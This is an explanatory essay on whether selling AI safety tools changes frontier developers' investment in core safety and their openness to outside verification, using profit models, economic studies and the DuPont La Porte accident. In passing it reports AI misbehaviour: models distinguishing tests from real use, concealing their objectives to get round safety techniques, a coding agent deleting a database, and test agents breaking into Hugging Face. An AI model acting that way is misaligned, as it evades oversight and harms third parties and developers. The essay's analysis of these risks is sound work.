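# Selling AI Safety Tools: Effects on Developers' Safety Investment and External Verification

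## What is being sold, and the two decisions it may affect

AI safety tools are software and services that test, monitor, filter or defend AI systems or the people who use them. Specialist security firms sell many of them, as do OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude) and Google (Gemini), the companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier models. These developers earn money from their models and from products that make models safer to use or protect customers against attackers who use models.

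The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that most risk management remains voluntary, though a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some practices into law. It counted 12 companies that published or updated a plan for managing the risks of their models in 2025. Developers therefore largely make two decisions themselves: how much to spend on making their own models safe, and how far to let outsiders check the result. Revenue from safety tools might increase or reduce either the spending or the outside checking, or have no effect. The effect depends a good deal on what the developer is selling.

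### Four kinds of product

One kind of safety tool is a filter or monitor, such as Google's Model Armor, which screens what passes between a model and its users in both directions. It looks for jailbreaks (prompts written to get a model past its restrictions), prompt injection (instructions hidden in a document or web page that the model reads) and personal data in the model's output. The Google Cloud *Model Armor* page lists a price of $0.10 per million tokens (fragments of text about the size of a short word) after a free allowance of 2 million a month. Google has built Model Armor into its own AI services, but it also works on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so Google can earn money from weaknesses in its rivals' models as well as its own.

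Testing tools are used earlier, before a customer deploys an AI system. They attack the system and record which attacks succeed. One such tool is Promptfoo, which OpenAI agreed to buy in March (OpenAI, 2026). Promptfoo's *Testing Google Cloud Model Armor* explains how to use the tool to test Google's filter.

A third group of products defends customers against attacks that AI makes easier. It includes Anthropic's *Claude Security*, which scans a company's code for flaws and proposes patches, and OpenAI's *Daybreak*, a package of models and workflows for cyber defence. These products belong in a study of incentives because demand for such scanners should rise with the skill of the attackers' models, which the developers themselves are improving. Some people in the security trade would leave them out. The security executive Lenny Zeltser (2026), in *Five Questions to Answer Before Buying an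 AI Security Product*, advises buyers to name the asset that a product protects. By this test, a product that protects ordinary code is ordinary security software, however much AI it contains. The test is sound advice for a buyer but unsuitable for deciding which products affect developers' incentives.

Safety can also be a quality of the main product, with no price of its own. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A customer who subscribes to such a model also gets the safeguards.

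This last kind is core safety rather than a safety tool. Core safety means how safe the developer's own model is before anyone adds a tool to it. A customer can switch off Model Armor, or buy another firm's filter, and still have the same Gemini model, but can't remove or replace the training that went into it. If a safer model wins more customers, the developer earns the extra revenue from the model rather than from a tool.

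Much of the debate does not distinguish between the two. Security Boulevard's *OpenAI Acquires Security Startup Promptfoo to Fortify AI Agents* (2026) quoted Ashley, an analyst at the Futurum Group, who described testing and monitoring as "the conditions enterprises set before agents touch production systems". This claim, which may well be right, is about what a developer needs in order to sell agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own). Hobbhahn's *The case for AGI safety products* argues for companies that sell products which both increase safety and make a profit. One reader replied that work on making AI controllable also makes it more reliable and therefore more valuable to deploy, but that too is value in the main product.

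The mix-up matters because it can settle the question in advance. If "selling safety" includes selling safer models, then a developer that sells more safety has, by definition, invested in core safety, and no conflict between the two could be found. We can ask whether selling a filter leads a developer to build a model that needs less filtering only if we treat the filter and the model as separate items.

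### Developers and independent vendors

Most sellers of safety tools don't train frontier models. Zeltser and a colleague, Sounil Yu, keep a catalogue of 239 products that defend AI systems. The largest group, according to Zeltser's guide for buyers, is filters and monitors like Model Armor. In his essay, Hobbhahn names some of the younger firms: Goodfire, which builds tools for examining how models work internally; Irregular, which works on the overlap between AI and computer security; and Gray Swan, which specialises in attacking AI systems to find their faults. Hobbhahn's own organisation, Apollo Research, has also started to build products.

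An independent vendor of safety tools may do better business when models are unsafe, but it does not decide how safe they are. The incentives of a developer that sells tools deserve separate attention because it also makes that decision for its own models.

The two groups are less separate than they look. Acquirers have already bought more than one in ten of the products in Zeltser's catalogue, and a vendor is no longer independent once a developer buys it. Vendors also build on developers' models. OpenAI's *Daybreak Defense Network* lists Check Point, which uses OpenAI's cyber models across its security platform, and Cisco, which is trying them in its scanners. A customer of such a firm may be paying a developer indirectly.

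### Safety investment and external verification

Safety investment is the money, staff and computing power that a developer devotes to core safety, plus any delay it accepts for that purpose. Delay counts because a finished model earns nothing until it is released, while competitors keep selling theirs. Money spent on building a tool for sale does not count. A developer could hire a hundred engineers to improve a commercial filter, and its own model would be no safer unless it applied what they learned to the model's training.

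External verification means that a body outside the developer's control checks the developer's safety claims, with enough access to find them false. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, use "verification" similarly, to mean confirming whether a specific claim is true. They want auditors to have deep access to information that companies do not publish. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives a similar account of what evaluators need, including expertise and independence from the company.

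Both conditions, control and access, come in degrees. Anthropic has given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* adds that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, though it can require narrow redactions and keeps customer data and model architecture off limits. Evaluators on the lowest of Anthropic's three tiers need the company's approval before they publish anything, so the public may never learn that they found a claim false.

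OpenAI's programme, announced in November 2026, is narrower than the METR arrangement. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told Boise State Public Radio that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask for further interviews and that it expects to deepen the arrangement over time.

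Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for such differences, with four levels of assurance. At the lower levels, the auditor relies on what the company chooses to supply. At the highest, the auditor can rule out serious deception by the company. In January 2026 they put the best existing practice at the first level and judged the top two not yet feasible. METR's new access came nine months later, so their rating of existing practice may be out of date.

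Verification also has its own budget. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in the capacity to evaluate models from inside the developer (*Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). This spending makes models safer only if someone acts on the evaluators' findings.

The two decisions can move in opposite directions, as they did at Anthropic in February 2026. Since 2023 the company has published a Responsible Scaling Policy, which describes how it plans to assess and reduce catastrophic risks from its models. Many readers took the earlier versions as a promise to stop development whenever safeguards fell behind, even if no other company stopped. Version 3.0 backed away from that. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix of commitments related to competitors and a section on external review, which sets rules for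 choosing reviewers and giving them access. The Anthropic employee who led the rewriting defended both changes in the essay *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, arguing that the company had always kept the right to revise its commitments and that some of the old requirements were distorting its safety work. Two months later Anthropic expanded external review by giving its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a say in choosing the company's directors, the power to request outside reviews and approve the reviewers.

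So a promise of delay became weaker while outside checking became stronger. This does not show that safety investment fell overall. Anthropic also reported in April that it had launched a set of ambitious safety research projects, and spending on those may have outweighed the weaker promise. The outside checking also remained incomplete. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the Oxford research centre GovAI, welcomed the new risk reports but noted that they still rest largely on what the company reports about itself. The case still shows that evidence about one decision cannot be used as evidence about the other.

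### Externalities and credence goods

Markets can get safety wrong in two different ways. One is an externality, which is harm that falls on people who are neither buyer nor seller. Factory smoke is the textbook case. With AI, a fraudster might pay for a model and use it to write convincing messages to pensioners. The subscription price doesn't include the pensioners' losses, so apart from the risk of lawsuits and damage to reputation, neither buyer nor seller has a commercial reason to consider them. Bengio and colleagues describe such misuse for scams, fraud and blackmail as well documented, although nobody has good figures on how common it is. Brundage and colleagues make the broader point that people outside the companies bear risks from AI systems that they have little ability to scrutinise or contest.

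The other problem arises with a credence good, a product or service whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. For example, a driver who has paid for a new gearbox often cannot tell whether the old one needed replacing, and has to trust the mechanic.

Safety tools are often like the gearbox, in that the customer cannot easily tell how well they work. If a company runs a filter for a month without a known incident, the filter may have stopped every attack, it may have missed some that nobody has noticed yet, or there may have been no attacks. A code scanner is a partial exception, because the customer can reproduce each flaw it reports but cannot see the flaws it missed. Sellers do not always make their products easier to judge. Zeltser complains that vendors name products after ambitions and that one demonstration can serve several different sales pitches.

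Core safety is even harder to judge, and sometimes the seller cannot judge it either. Bengio and colleagues warn that models now more often distinguish a test from real use, so the developer's own checks can miss a dangerous ability. Brundage and colleagues argue that careless developers make similar claims to careful ones at lower cost, and a buyer who cannot tell them apart has little reason to pay the careful developer more.

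An audit that buyers trusted would greatly reduce the credence problem but do much less about externalities. Even a customer who knew exactly how useful a model was to fraudsters would have no reason to pay extra to protect strangers, unless a court, an insurer or a regulator attached consequences to the audit's findings.

### A profit equation

A small equation makes the argument about investment easier to follow:

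profit = R(s) + T(s) − C(s)

The letter s stands for the level of core safety. R is revenue from the model, T is revenue from safety tools, and C is the cost of reaching that level, including delay. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

Let R = 6s, so that each unit of core safety brings in 6 more from customers of the model. Let C = s², so that each unit costs more than the one before (1, then 3, 5 and 7). A developer without tools stops at s = 3, because the third unit earns 6 and costs 5, but the fourth would cost 7. Equivalently, profit is 6s − s², and its slope, 6 − 2s, is zero at s = 3.

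If the developer also sells tools, and tool revenue rises by 2 for every unit of core safety, each unit earns 8 in total. The fourth unit becomes worth its cost, and the developer chooses s = 4. If tool revenue instead falls by 2 for every unit, each unit earns only 4, the third is no longer worth its cost, and the developer chooses s = 2. The table gives the profit at each level of core safety, with T = 2s in the rising case and T = 10 − 2s in the falling case.

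| Core safety (s) | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit without tools | 5 | 8 | **9** | 8 | 5 |
| Profit if T = 2s | 7 | 12 | 15 | **16** | 15 |
| Profit if T = 10 − 2s | 13 | **14** | 13 | 10 | 5 |

In the bottom row the developer earns 14, compared with 9 without tools, and its model is less safe. The size of tool revenue does not by itself affect the choice. A developer that earned a flat 50 from tools, however safe its model, would still pick s = 3. This assumes that the developer can pay for any profitable spending; a flat 50 might make a difference to one that is short of cash. The dispute about investment is therefore about the sign of that slope, meaning whether a safer model helps its developer sell tools or leaves customers with less need of them.

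The developer's calculation leaves out externalities. Suppose each unit of core safety also spares outsiders harm worth 4. Counting that benefit, each unit is worth 10 even without tools, and the best level of core safety is 5. All three of the developer's choices are below that level, including the one that tool revenue raised.

The credence problem lowers R, the reward for each unit of safety. Customers pay for the safety they believe they are getting, so an improvement earns less if they cannot see it. If R falls from 6 to 4, a developer with no tools cuts its safety level from 3 to 2. Trusted outside verification could restore R to 6, which gives a careful developer a reason to want it and a careless one a reason to avoid it.

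The slope of T is hard to measure in real companies because T itself is hard to locate. Anthropic's *Use Claude Security* lists the price of a scan as the cost of the tokens it consumes, with no platform fee, so the income is recorded as ordinary use of the model. Google Cloud's *Cost of building and deploying AI models in Agent Platform* lists CodeMender, Google's agent for repairing code, at the same rate per token as the Gemini models that run it. Google includes Model Armor in its Gemini Enterprise subscription, so a single price covers the model and the filter.

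## The case that revenue from safety raises investment in it

The argument that selling safety tools makes a developer's own models safer has four premises. First, customers will pay for safety. Second, the revenue funds safety work and gives safety staff more say over budgets. Third, making and running the tools teaches the developer lessons it can apply to its own models. Fourth, a company known for safety loses more when something goes wrong, so it takes more care. These effects enter the profit equation through different terms. For example, know-how lowers the cost of core safety, and reputation raises the return on it.

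### Hobbhahn's argument for safety products

Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research makes the most detailed case, in *The case for AGI safety products*. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which Hobbhahn uses to mean AI that can automate AI safety research, for example by competently running a project that would take a human expert six months or more. He defines an AGI safety product as one that makes such systems meaningfully safer and earns a profit. It should speed up safety work in particular, and there should be a clear reason to expect it to help with AGI-level systems too. Improving it for paying customers should also improve safety at the frontier. He thinks the products that could qualify include tools for evaluating models, monitoring agents and attacking AI systems to find their faults.

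Hobbhahn first argues that, in some fields, meeting customers' needs and reducing extreme risks are now close enough for a company to pursue both. He expects AGI to be a scaled-up version of current systems, so much of what works on today's models should carry over. He also sees overlap between ordinary and extreme problems. Companies want to stop models from leaking private data, while safety researchers worry about a model that secretly works against its own developer. But access controls that stop a malicious employee also restrain a misaligned model, and engineers can adapt a well-calibrated monitor from one kind of failure to another. Hobbhahn says that almost everything depends on this transfer, so someone who thinks AGI safety requires a theoretical breakthrough should reject his proposal.

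He also suggests that safety could become a huge market, because if AI takes over more and more of the economy, the people overseeing it will need tools to keep it safe. He compares this to IT security, which is about 5 to 10% of the IT market.

A third argument is that investors can supply the large sums that automated safety work could use. Hobbhahn expects AI to do more of the testing and monitoring of other AI, and thinks an organisation could usefully spend $10 million to $100 million on computing power for automated safety work in 2026 or 2027. He also guesses that investors move faster than philanthropists.

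Finally, Hobbhahn thinks ordinary businesses would start providing safety too late, even if it is profitable. Someone has to create the market, few people outside the safety field have the necessary expertise, and a company that waits for customers to complain can't prevent a catastrophe that has not happened before.

Companies buy IT security largely because a breach would hurt them, so the comparison shows only that buyers can sustain a large industry when the danger is to themselves. It doesn't show who would earn the money. A large security market also doesn't mean that the underlying software is secure, since some of the spending goes on defending software that its makers shipped with flaws. Hobbhahn allows that the share could be much lower if alignment (getting a model to pursue the aims its developers intend) turns out to be easy, and much higher if safety becomes the main obstacle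 to using AI.

Hobbhahn is mainly defending companies like his own, which train no frontier models. He still thinks the biggest opportunities for safety work are at the developers, and he wants independent companies partly because they have "purer incentives". The prospect of a large market applies to developers too, because a customer can buy a filter from either kind of seller. The argument about scale mostly doesn't apply to them, because a large developer already has the capital and computing power that a start-up would seek from investors. Transfer might be easier inside a developer, where the people who build the filter and the people who train the model work for the same company. Hobbhahn also relies on founders caring about extreme risks, which is harder to assume of a product team with sales targets. He admits that even mission-driven companies can get "pulled sideways".

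A reader who was considering building safety monitors raised another concern, that they might in practice be tools for making AI reliable enough for commercial use, which a developer's product team would build even if the developer didn't care about safety. Someone from Apollo replied that monitors probably make commercial AI more useful but are unlikely to advance the frontier. That answer is more convincing for Apollo than for a developer. If a bank uses more of a developer's agents because it has the developer's monitor, the developer also earns revenue from the agents and can spend it on training a more capable model.

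### Whether customers pay for safety

Developers say that customers value safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told *Fortune* that businesses want models that are easy to control and understand, according to Semafor's *Anthropic reportedly preparing for IPO* (2025). The company repeated the claim in a draft of its prospectus, the document that a company must publish for investors before it first sells shares to the public. Reuters reviewed the draft in September 2026, and *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* (Wang and Soni, 2026) quotes Anthropic's belief that, if companies build trustworthy AI, "the market will reward it".

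Anthropic had more than 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 over the 12 months to September 2026, up from about 950 a year earlier, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). But these customers were buying capable models, and the count doesn't show how much of what they paid was for safety. In its draft prospectus, Anthropic attributed customer usage, and therefore revenue, to new models.

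Some customers find safeguards a nuisance. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) compared two releases in September. OpenAI warned that the safeguards on its Astra model might mistakenly flag legitimate work and slow or stop it. Anthropic promoted its new models partly by saying that medical and biology questions would trigger 85% fewer interventions, and that some users would see roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interventions.

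The percentages count interventions of every kind, so they could mean that customers pay for less safety or that they pay for a more accurate filter. Interrupting a doctor who asks a legitimate question protects nobody, and a more accurate filter could do so less often while stopping as many would-be poisoners as before. At a minimum, the percentages show that a developer can win customers by doing real safety work to improve accuracy, or by loosening the filter without doing any such work.

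The US government went further and punished a developer for its restrictions. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for all lawful purposes, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026, President Trump said he had directed federal agencies to stop using the company's technology. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company's prospectus warned of other customers delaying purchases because of the dispute.

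### Tsoy's model of safety and access fees

Even when customers value safety, a developer's spending is affected only if some of the benefit reaches the developer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses game theory to work out how much of the benefit does. In the model, one developer supplies a language model to several competing clients, such as travel agencies with chatbots. If a chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, only the agency's reputation is damaged.

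The parties move in this order, each looking ahead to what the others will do:

1. The developer decides how much to invest in safety.
2. Each client bargains with the developer over its fee for access to the model.
3. Each client decides how much safety training to add for its own use.
4. The clients decide how much to produce, and the market sets their prices.

A client's cost for each unit it produces is

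cost = a + b / N^β

Here, a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b measures how much accidents cost the client, and N is the effective amount of data used in safety training. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents become rarer as N grows. If β is 0.5, for example, the client needs four times as much data to halve the accident penalty.

N itself has two parts:

N = k + n^ρ

The client contributes k examples from its own business, and the developer contributes n general ones, which are worth n^ρ of the client's. The exponent ρ is between 0 and 1 because general examples fit the client's work less well. If ρ is 0.5, for example, 10,000 general examples are worth 100 of the client's own.

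The developer invests because a safer model is worth more to clients, so it can bargain for a higher fee. But it pays the whole cost of the investment and receives only a share of the gain. Suppose ten agencies would each gain 3 from an improvement that costs the developer 20. Together they would gain 30, so the industry would be better off. If the developer can bargain for only half of each agency's gain, it earns 15 and does not make the improvement. The agencies would collectively be willing to pay more, but each bargains separately.

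Clients, by contrast, can want more safety training than would maximise industry profit. A travel agency with lower accident costs can take business from its rivals, which benefits the agency but not the industry as a whole. With five clients and a substitutability between their products of 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, a cut in costs is worth about 2.3 times as much to the client as to the industry under Tsoy's formulas. If β is 1, each client then aims for about 1.5 times the amount of safety training that would maximise industry profit. This is too much only from the industry's point of view, since neither industry profit nor Tsoy's main measure of welfare counts the harm that accidents do to consumers.

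The model's implication for core safety is less encouraging. Each client has a target for N and adds just enough of its own data to reach it. When the developer invests more, the clients invest less, so the finished chatbots are no safer until the developer's contribution alone exceeds the target. Until then, the developer's extra work saves the clients money, and the developer gets part of that saving through the fee.

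Tsoy therefore gives a sound reason to expect some investment in core safety from a developer that cares only about profit. Clients in Tsoy's model pay for safety through their access fees, and the developer sells no separate filter or monitor, so the reason doesn't depend on safety tools. It does depend on clients knowing how safe the AI is when they bargain, which is doubtful for a credence good. Tsoy also deliberately leaves out catastrophic risks. The cost formula covers frequent, minor errors that become rarer as developers collect more data, and the client bears the cost of each one. An AI that helped someone start an epidemic would mostly harm people who had no part in setting the fee.

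### When the developer leaves safety to its clients

In *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) study a similar supply chain and find that a weak safety rule can make products less safe. In the simplest version of their model, a developer makes a general-purpose AI with some level of safety, and a specialist adapts it for a particular use and can make it safer. They share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. A regulator may set a minimum safety level for either of them.

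A numerical example that fits their formulas shows how the rule backfires. Suppose each unit of safety in the finished product brings in revenue of 4, which the two parties split equally, and each party's cost is the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, the developer and the specialist each add 1 unit, so the product reaches 2 and each party makes a profit of 3. Now suppose the regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 1.8. The developer can choose to add nothing, because the specialist still profits from building all 1.8 units. The developer's profit rises to 3.6, the specialist's falls to 0.36, and the product is less safe than without the rule. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable minimum standards for both parties avoid this, since neither can then leave all the work to the other.

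Weak rules do not backfire in Tsoy's model, as they can in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Tsoy attributes the difference to the earlier model's use of simple quadratic costs and its lack of direct modelling of competition and bargaining. The timing of the bargain probably also matters a good deal. In the earlier model, the parties agree on how to split revenue before the developer invests, so the developer cannot charge the specialist for any expense its investment saves them. In Tsoy's model, they bargain after the developer has invested, so it can charge for those savings.

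Applied to safety tools, the two models imply that a developer will be tempted to leave safety to its customers when it can rely on them to add protection and isn't paid for making that protection unnecessary. Neither model includes a developer that also sells the protection.

### Money and influence inside the company

A small company might need revenue from an earlier product to fund its most important safety work. A commenter on Hobbhahn's essay argued that founders should first build whatever sells, then return a year later with more capital and a larger team to build the product that matters most for safety.

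The largest developers are in a different position. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports from Anthropic's prospectus that the company had $112.4 billion in cash and $19.3 billion in short-term investments at the end of June 2026. Its revenue in the third quarter was $16.8 billion. If safety tools brought in 5 to 10% of that, as in Hobbhahn's comparison with IT security, they would earn $0.8 billion to $1.7 billion a quarter. That would pay for a lot of safety research, but Anthropic could already afford to spend that much.

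Anthropic describes its funds as limited. In its draft prospectus, it called safety efforts "resource-intensive" and described dividing money between computing power, expensive staff and safety, according to Wang and Soni. It has also promised to buy up to $807 billion of computing power, according to a *New York Times* tally quoted by The Indian Express. But the scarce resource may be computing power rather than money, and selling filters does not create more of it. Anthropic said that safety work took about 6% of the computing power it used for AI research in a sample week in July. A safety team that wants more has to take it from other researchers or from paying customers.

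Revenue might help by giving safety teams more influence. The draft prospectus described returns on safety investment as unclear. A team whose product brings in $500 million a year can point to a clear return when it asks for staff and computing power, which a team that only prevents accidents can't do. But the sales figures justify spending on the product. An executive who sees that a filter makes money has a reason to hire more filter engineers, but would need another reason to delay the next model.

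Senior managers can move resources to safety without any such sales. InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude из-за риска бесконтрольного саморазвития* (2026) reported in December that Anthropic had delayed the start of training for its flagship model by six weeks and moved more than 100 specialists to safety and security departments. Amodei said the company needed to improve its safety and control systems, and that the main risk was AI that builds more powerful versions of itself faster than people can follow. The delay and the staff transfers are both safety investment in the strict sense, and he justified them by citing this danger, without mentioning demand for a product.

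### What developers could learn from customers

Hobbhahn expects a company that sells safety products to see failures that researchers would otherwise struggle to find. Customers use AI in more ways than any laboratory can imitate, and the seller can check whether its fixes work.

Privacy is one obstacle. The commenter who was considering monitors liked the idea of collecting realistic examples of misbehaviour but noted that they might contain customers' proprietary code. A company can still learn general lessons, such as which kinds of monitor raise too many false alarms, without keeping the code.

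A developer also has less to learn from its tools than an independent vendor does, because it can already study how people use its models, within the limits of its contracts. It learns most when the tools collect data it doesn't get from its own models. For example, Google's Model Armor can screen traffic to other companies' models, so Google could learn about attacks that its own customers have not yet faced.

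More seriously, developers may not learn much about rare and severe failures from everyday ones. A filter may catch thousands of attempts to extract personal data in a week without ever encountering a model that is hiding its aims. According to Nolan, Anthropic said in its prospectus that its models had become better at getting round some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline as a result. A monitor improved using the failures that customers notice could still miss this kind of concealment.

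Hobbhahn answers that early versions of the failures researchers predicted have been appearing since late 2024, and ordinary users now sometimes encounter them, as when a coding agent on the Replit platform deleted a database. If small deceptions precede large ones, a company that sees thousands of small ones should learn something useful. He considers monitoring the most promising case but says nobody has yet verified the idea in practice.

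### Reputation as a bond

A reputation for safety can work like a bond, which is money that someone deposits and forfeits by breaking a promise. Such a reputation takes years to earn and brings in customers, and a serious failure can destroy much of its value. A developer that sells safety tools arguably has more to lose from such a failure than one that doesn't, since customers who see its model misbehave may also stop trusting its filters.

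Anthropic's prospectus, which became public on October 26, 2026, shows how quickly a loss of trust could affect the company's revenue. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity*, its five biggest customers provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of the year, and many customers can stop spending at any time. Nolan reports that the company disclosed Amodei's personal reputation as a risk and warned that the dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" whoever wins in court.

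The prospectus was much less definite about what Anthropic would give up to keep its reputation. It used the capitalised term "Company Purpose", meaning the development of AI for the benefit of humanity, 42 times, but said the company could not assure investors of achieving it. Mowshowitz concluded that Anthropic was playing down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, and that it would not slow down unless the rest of the industry did too. Some of this is the normal caution of securities lawyers. It also reflects the audience, because a reputation for accepting expensive delays may worry shareholders even if it appeals to regulators.

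A company that values its reputation highly can protect it by making failures less likely or by making them less likely to become public, and the second can weaken the incentive for the first. Suppose a public failure would cost a developer 100, the chance of a failure is 10%, and the chance that a failure becomes public is 50%. The expected loss is 5. Spending 2 on safety to halve the chance of failure would save 2.5, a net gain of 0.5. Spending 1 on secrecy to cut the chance of exposure to 10% would save 4, a net gain of 3. Once the company has bought secrecy, halving the chance of failure would save only another 0.5, which is less than the 2 it would cost.

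If the developer's reputation were worth only 10, neither safety work nor concealment would be worth its cost. A more valuable reputation therefore strengthens the motives for both. Which motive is stronger depends on how likely failures are to be exposed. If outside evaluators with good access kept the chance of exposure at 90%, the same safety work would save 4.5, and the developer would have good reason to do it.

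Google is a discouraging precedent. The *Los Angeles Times* column recalls that its founders took the company public under the motto "Don't be evil". Seven years later the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, charged Google with deceptively breaching consumers' privacy. Google settled that case and a later one without admitting wrongdoing, and paid a then-record $22.5 million penalty in the second. Users can rarely see what a company does with their data, so they could not easily punish Google for breaking its promise.

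AI customers have not obviously been stricter. In February 2026, Anthropic weakened its promise to pause development. Its revenue kept rising steeply afterwards, by 45% in the third quarter alone according to Mowshowitz. This is weak evidence, because the quality of the models could have outweighed any loss of trust, and many customers may never have read the policy.

Most of the people who objected were not customers. In November the Center for AI Safety joined a public statement against Anthropic. Its *Anthropic is Not a Safe AI Company* (2026) presented the statement as a challenge to the company's safety branding before the share sale. Nolan's *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (2026) described a company losing allies who had helped to build it. Such critics can damage a developer's reputation with recruits and politicians, so the bond has some force even if customers ignore the criticism.

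A good reputation may also make a company less careful about its own conduct. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, the technology analyst Ben Thompson (2026) argues that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to pursue its business interests aggressively. On that account, staff who are sure their company is the responsible one can more easily persuade themselves that whatever helps it win is also good for safety.

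### DuPont and the deaths at La Porte

The chemical company DuPont sold safety consulting to other businesses for decades while running its own hazardous plants. If selling safety made a company practise it, DuPont should have run those plants with unusual care.

On November 15, 2014, about 24,000 pounds of methyl mercaptan, a highly toxic chemical, escaped at DuPont's insecticide plant in La Porte, Texas, killing three operators and a shift supervisor. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), an independent federal agency that investigates such accidents, published its findings in *Toxic Chemical Release at the DuPont La Porte Chemical Facility* (2019). The report attributed the release to flawed engineering design and a lack of adequate safeguards. It also blamed weaknesses in the plant's safety management on a culture that did not effectively support it.

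A waste-gas pipe installed as part of a $20 million project in 2011 kept filling with liquid. Managers gave workers daily instructions to drain the liquid inside the building instead of correcting the design, and did not specify extra breathing protection. The plant had set its gas alarms well above safe exposure limits, and the building had no lights or sirens to warn the people inside. Workers had grown used to detecting leaks by smell. Neither rooftop fan was working on the night of the accident, despite an "urgent" repair order nearly a month old. The CSB thought that working fans would probably not have prevented a lethal atmosphere inside the building.

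According to CSB's *Chemical Safety Board Uncovers Flaws at the DuPont Insecticide Plant*, La Porte was once a leader in inherently safer design, which means removing a hazard instead of guarding against it. The plant made well-known changes after 1984, when methyl isocyanate, which La Porte also used, leaked from a Union Carbide factory in Bhopal, India, and killed thousands of people. Thirty years later, the same insecticide unit at La Porte failed to control a different chemical.

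One accident cannot show that selling safety made DuPont less safe. A large chemical company runs many plants, and even a careful one may have a fatal release over several decades. Suppose the chance was 30% for a company that practised what it sold and 60% for one that did not. The deaths at La Porte would then double the odds that DuPont was the second kind of company, which is a modest shift. DuPont also comes to mind partly because the accident was so embarrassing, and people rarely write about a safety consultancy whose parent company has had no disasters. Better evidence would compare accident rates at DuPont's plants with rates at similar plants whose owners sold no safety advice. The case does show that we cannot assume a company that sells safety will reliably practise it.

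According to the CSB, DuPont's own auditors had identified the building's ventilation as a safety concern about five years before the accident, but the plant's managers never resolved it. The auditors recognised and reported the hazard, but they did not control the decision to repair it. A developer's tool team could be in the same position if it found a weakness in its own company's model and another department decided when to release the model.

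## Which kinds of safety customers pay for

Revenue from safety tools can pay only for protection that somebody wants to buy, and customers mostly want to protect themselves. A bank that uses AI agents worries about leaking its clients' records, about an agent obeying instructions hidden in an email, and about bad press after a chatbot insults someone. Any of these would cost the bank money. If an AI system helped someone make a biological weapon, or escaped its developer's control, most of the damage would fall on people who weren't customers.

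### Harm to the buyer and harm to others

Some invented figures show how large the gap in demand could be. Suppose the bank faces a 2% chance each year of a leak that would cost it $5 million. A filter that halved that chance would be worth $50,000 a year to the bank. Suppose another safeguard would cut the yearly chance of an engineered epidemic by one in 100,000, and the epidemic would cost the world $1 trillion, including $100 million for the bank. This safeguard would be worth $10 million a year to the world but only $1,000 to the bank. The bank might not pay even that, because it would get the same protection if other customers paid instead.

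The bank's filter stops attackers from harming the bank, but a safeguard that blocks help with weapons stops some of the developer's own customers from harming strangers. A customer planning a poisoning doesn't want that safeguard, and an honest biologist notices it only when it blocks a legitimate question.

Courts could narrow the gap by making buyers pay for harm to others, but Bengio and colleagues are unsure whether existing liability law can do this for AI. Victims may struggle to trace a harm to a specific design choice, and the developer, the firm that built the application, the firm that deployed it and the user may share responsibility.

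Loss of control can hurt buyers too, because an agent that exceeds its instructions inside a company's systems damages that company. There is therefore a market for software that watches agents. But a similar failure can happen in a developer's own tests. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Better containment would have protected Hugging Face, but OpenAI would have had to pay for it. OpenAI paused some work on its models after the incident, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A developer can therefore delay its own work for safety that no customer is buying.

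### When only one of two tasks pays

Research on extreme risks could continue without customers if the money from filters simply added to what a developer already spent. But filters and research may need the same people. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out what an employer should do when it can measure and reward only some of a worker's tasks.

One of their examples is a school that pays teachers according to test scores. The tests measure basic skills but not curiosity or creative thinking, so a teacher may work harder on the former and neglect the latter. In the simplest case, where the scores measure basic skills without error, the best bonus for each unit of basic skills is

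bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d

B₁ is the value to the school of one more unit of basic skills, and B₂ is the value of one more unit of the unmeasured teaching. The variable d is the amount of unmeasured teaching the teacher drops for each extra unit of basic skills. Holmstrom and Milgrom derive d from the teacher's costs of effort.

If B₁ is 10 and B₂ is 8, the best bonus is 6 when d is 0.5 and zero when d is 1.25. If preparing one lesson makes the other easier, d is negative, and at −0.5 the best bonus is 14. So the same bonus can help or harm the unmeasured task, depending on whether the tasks compete for effort.

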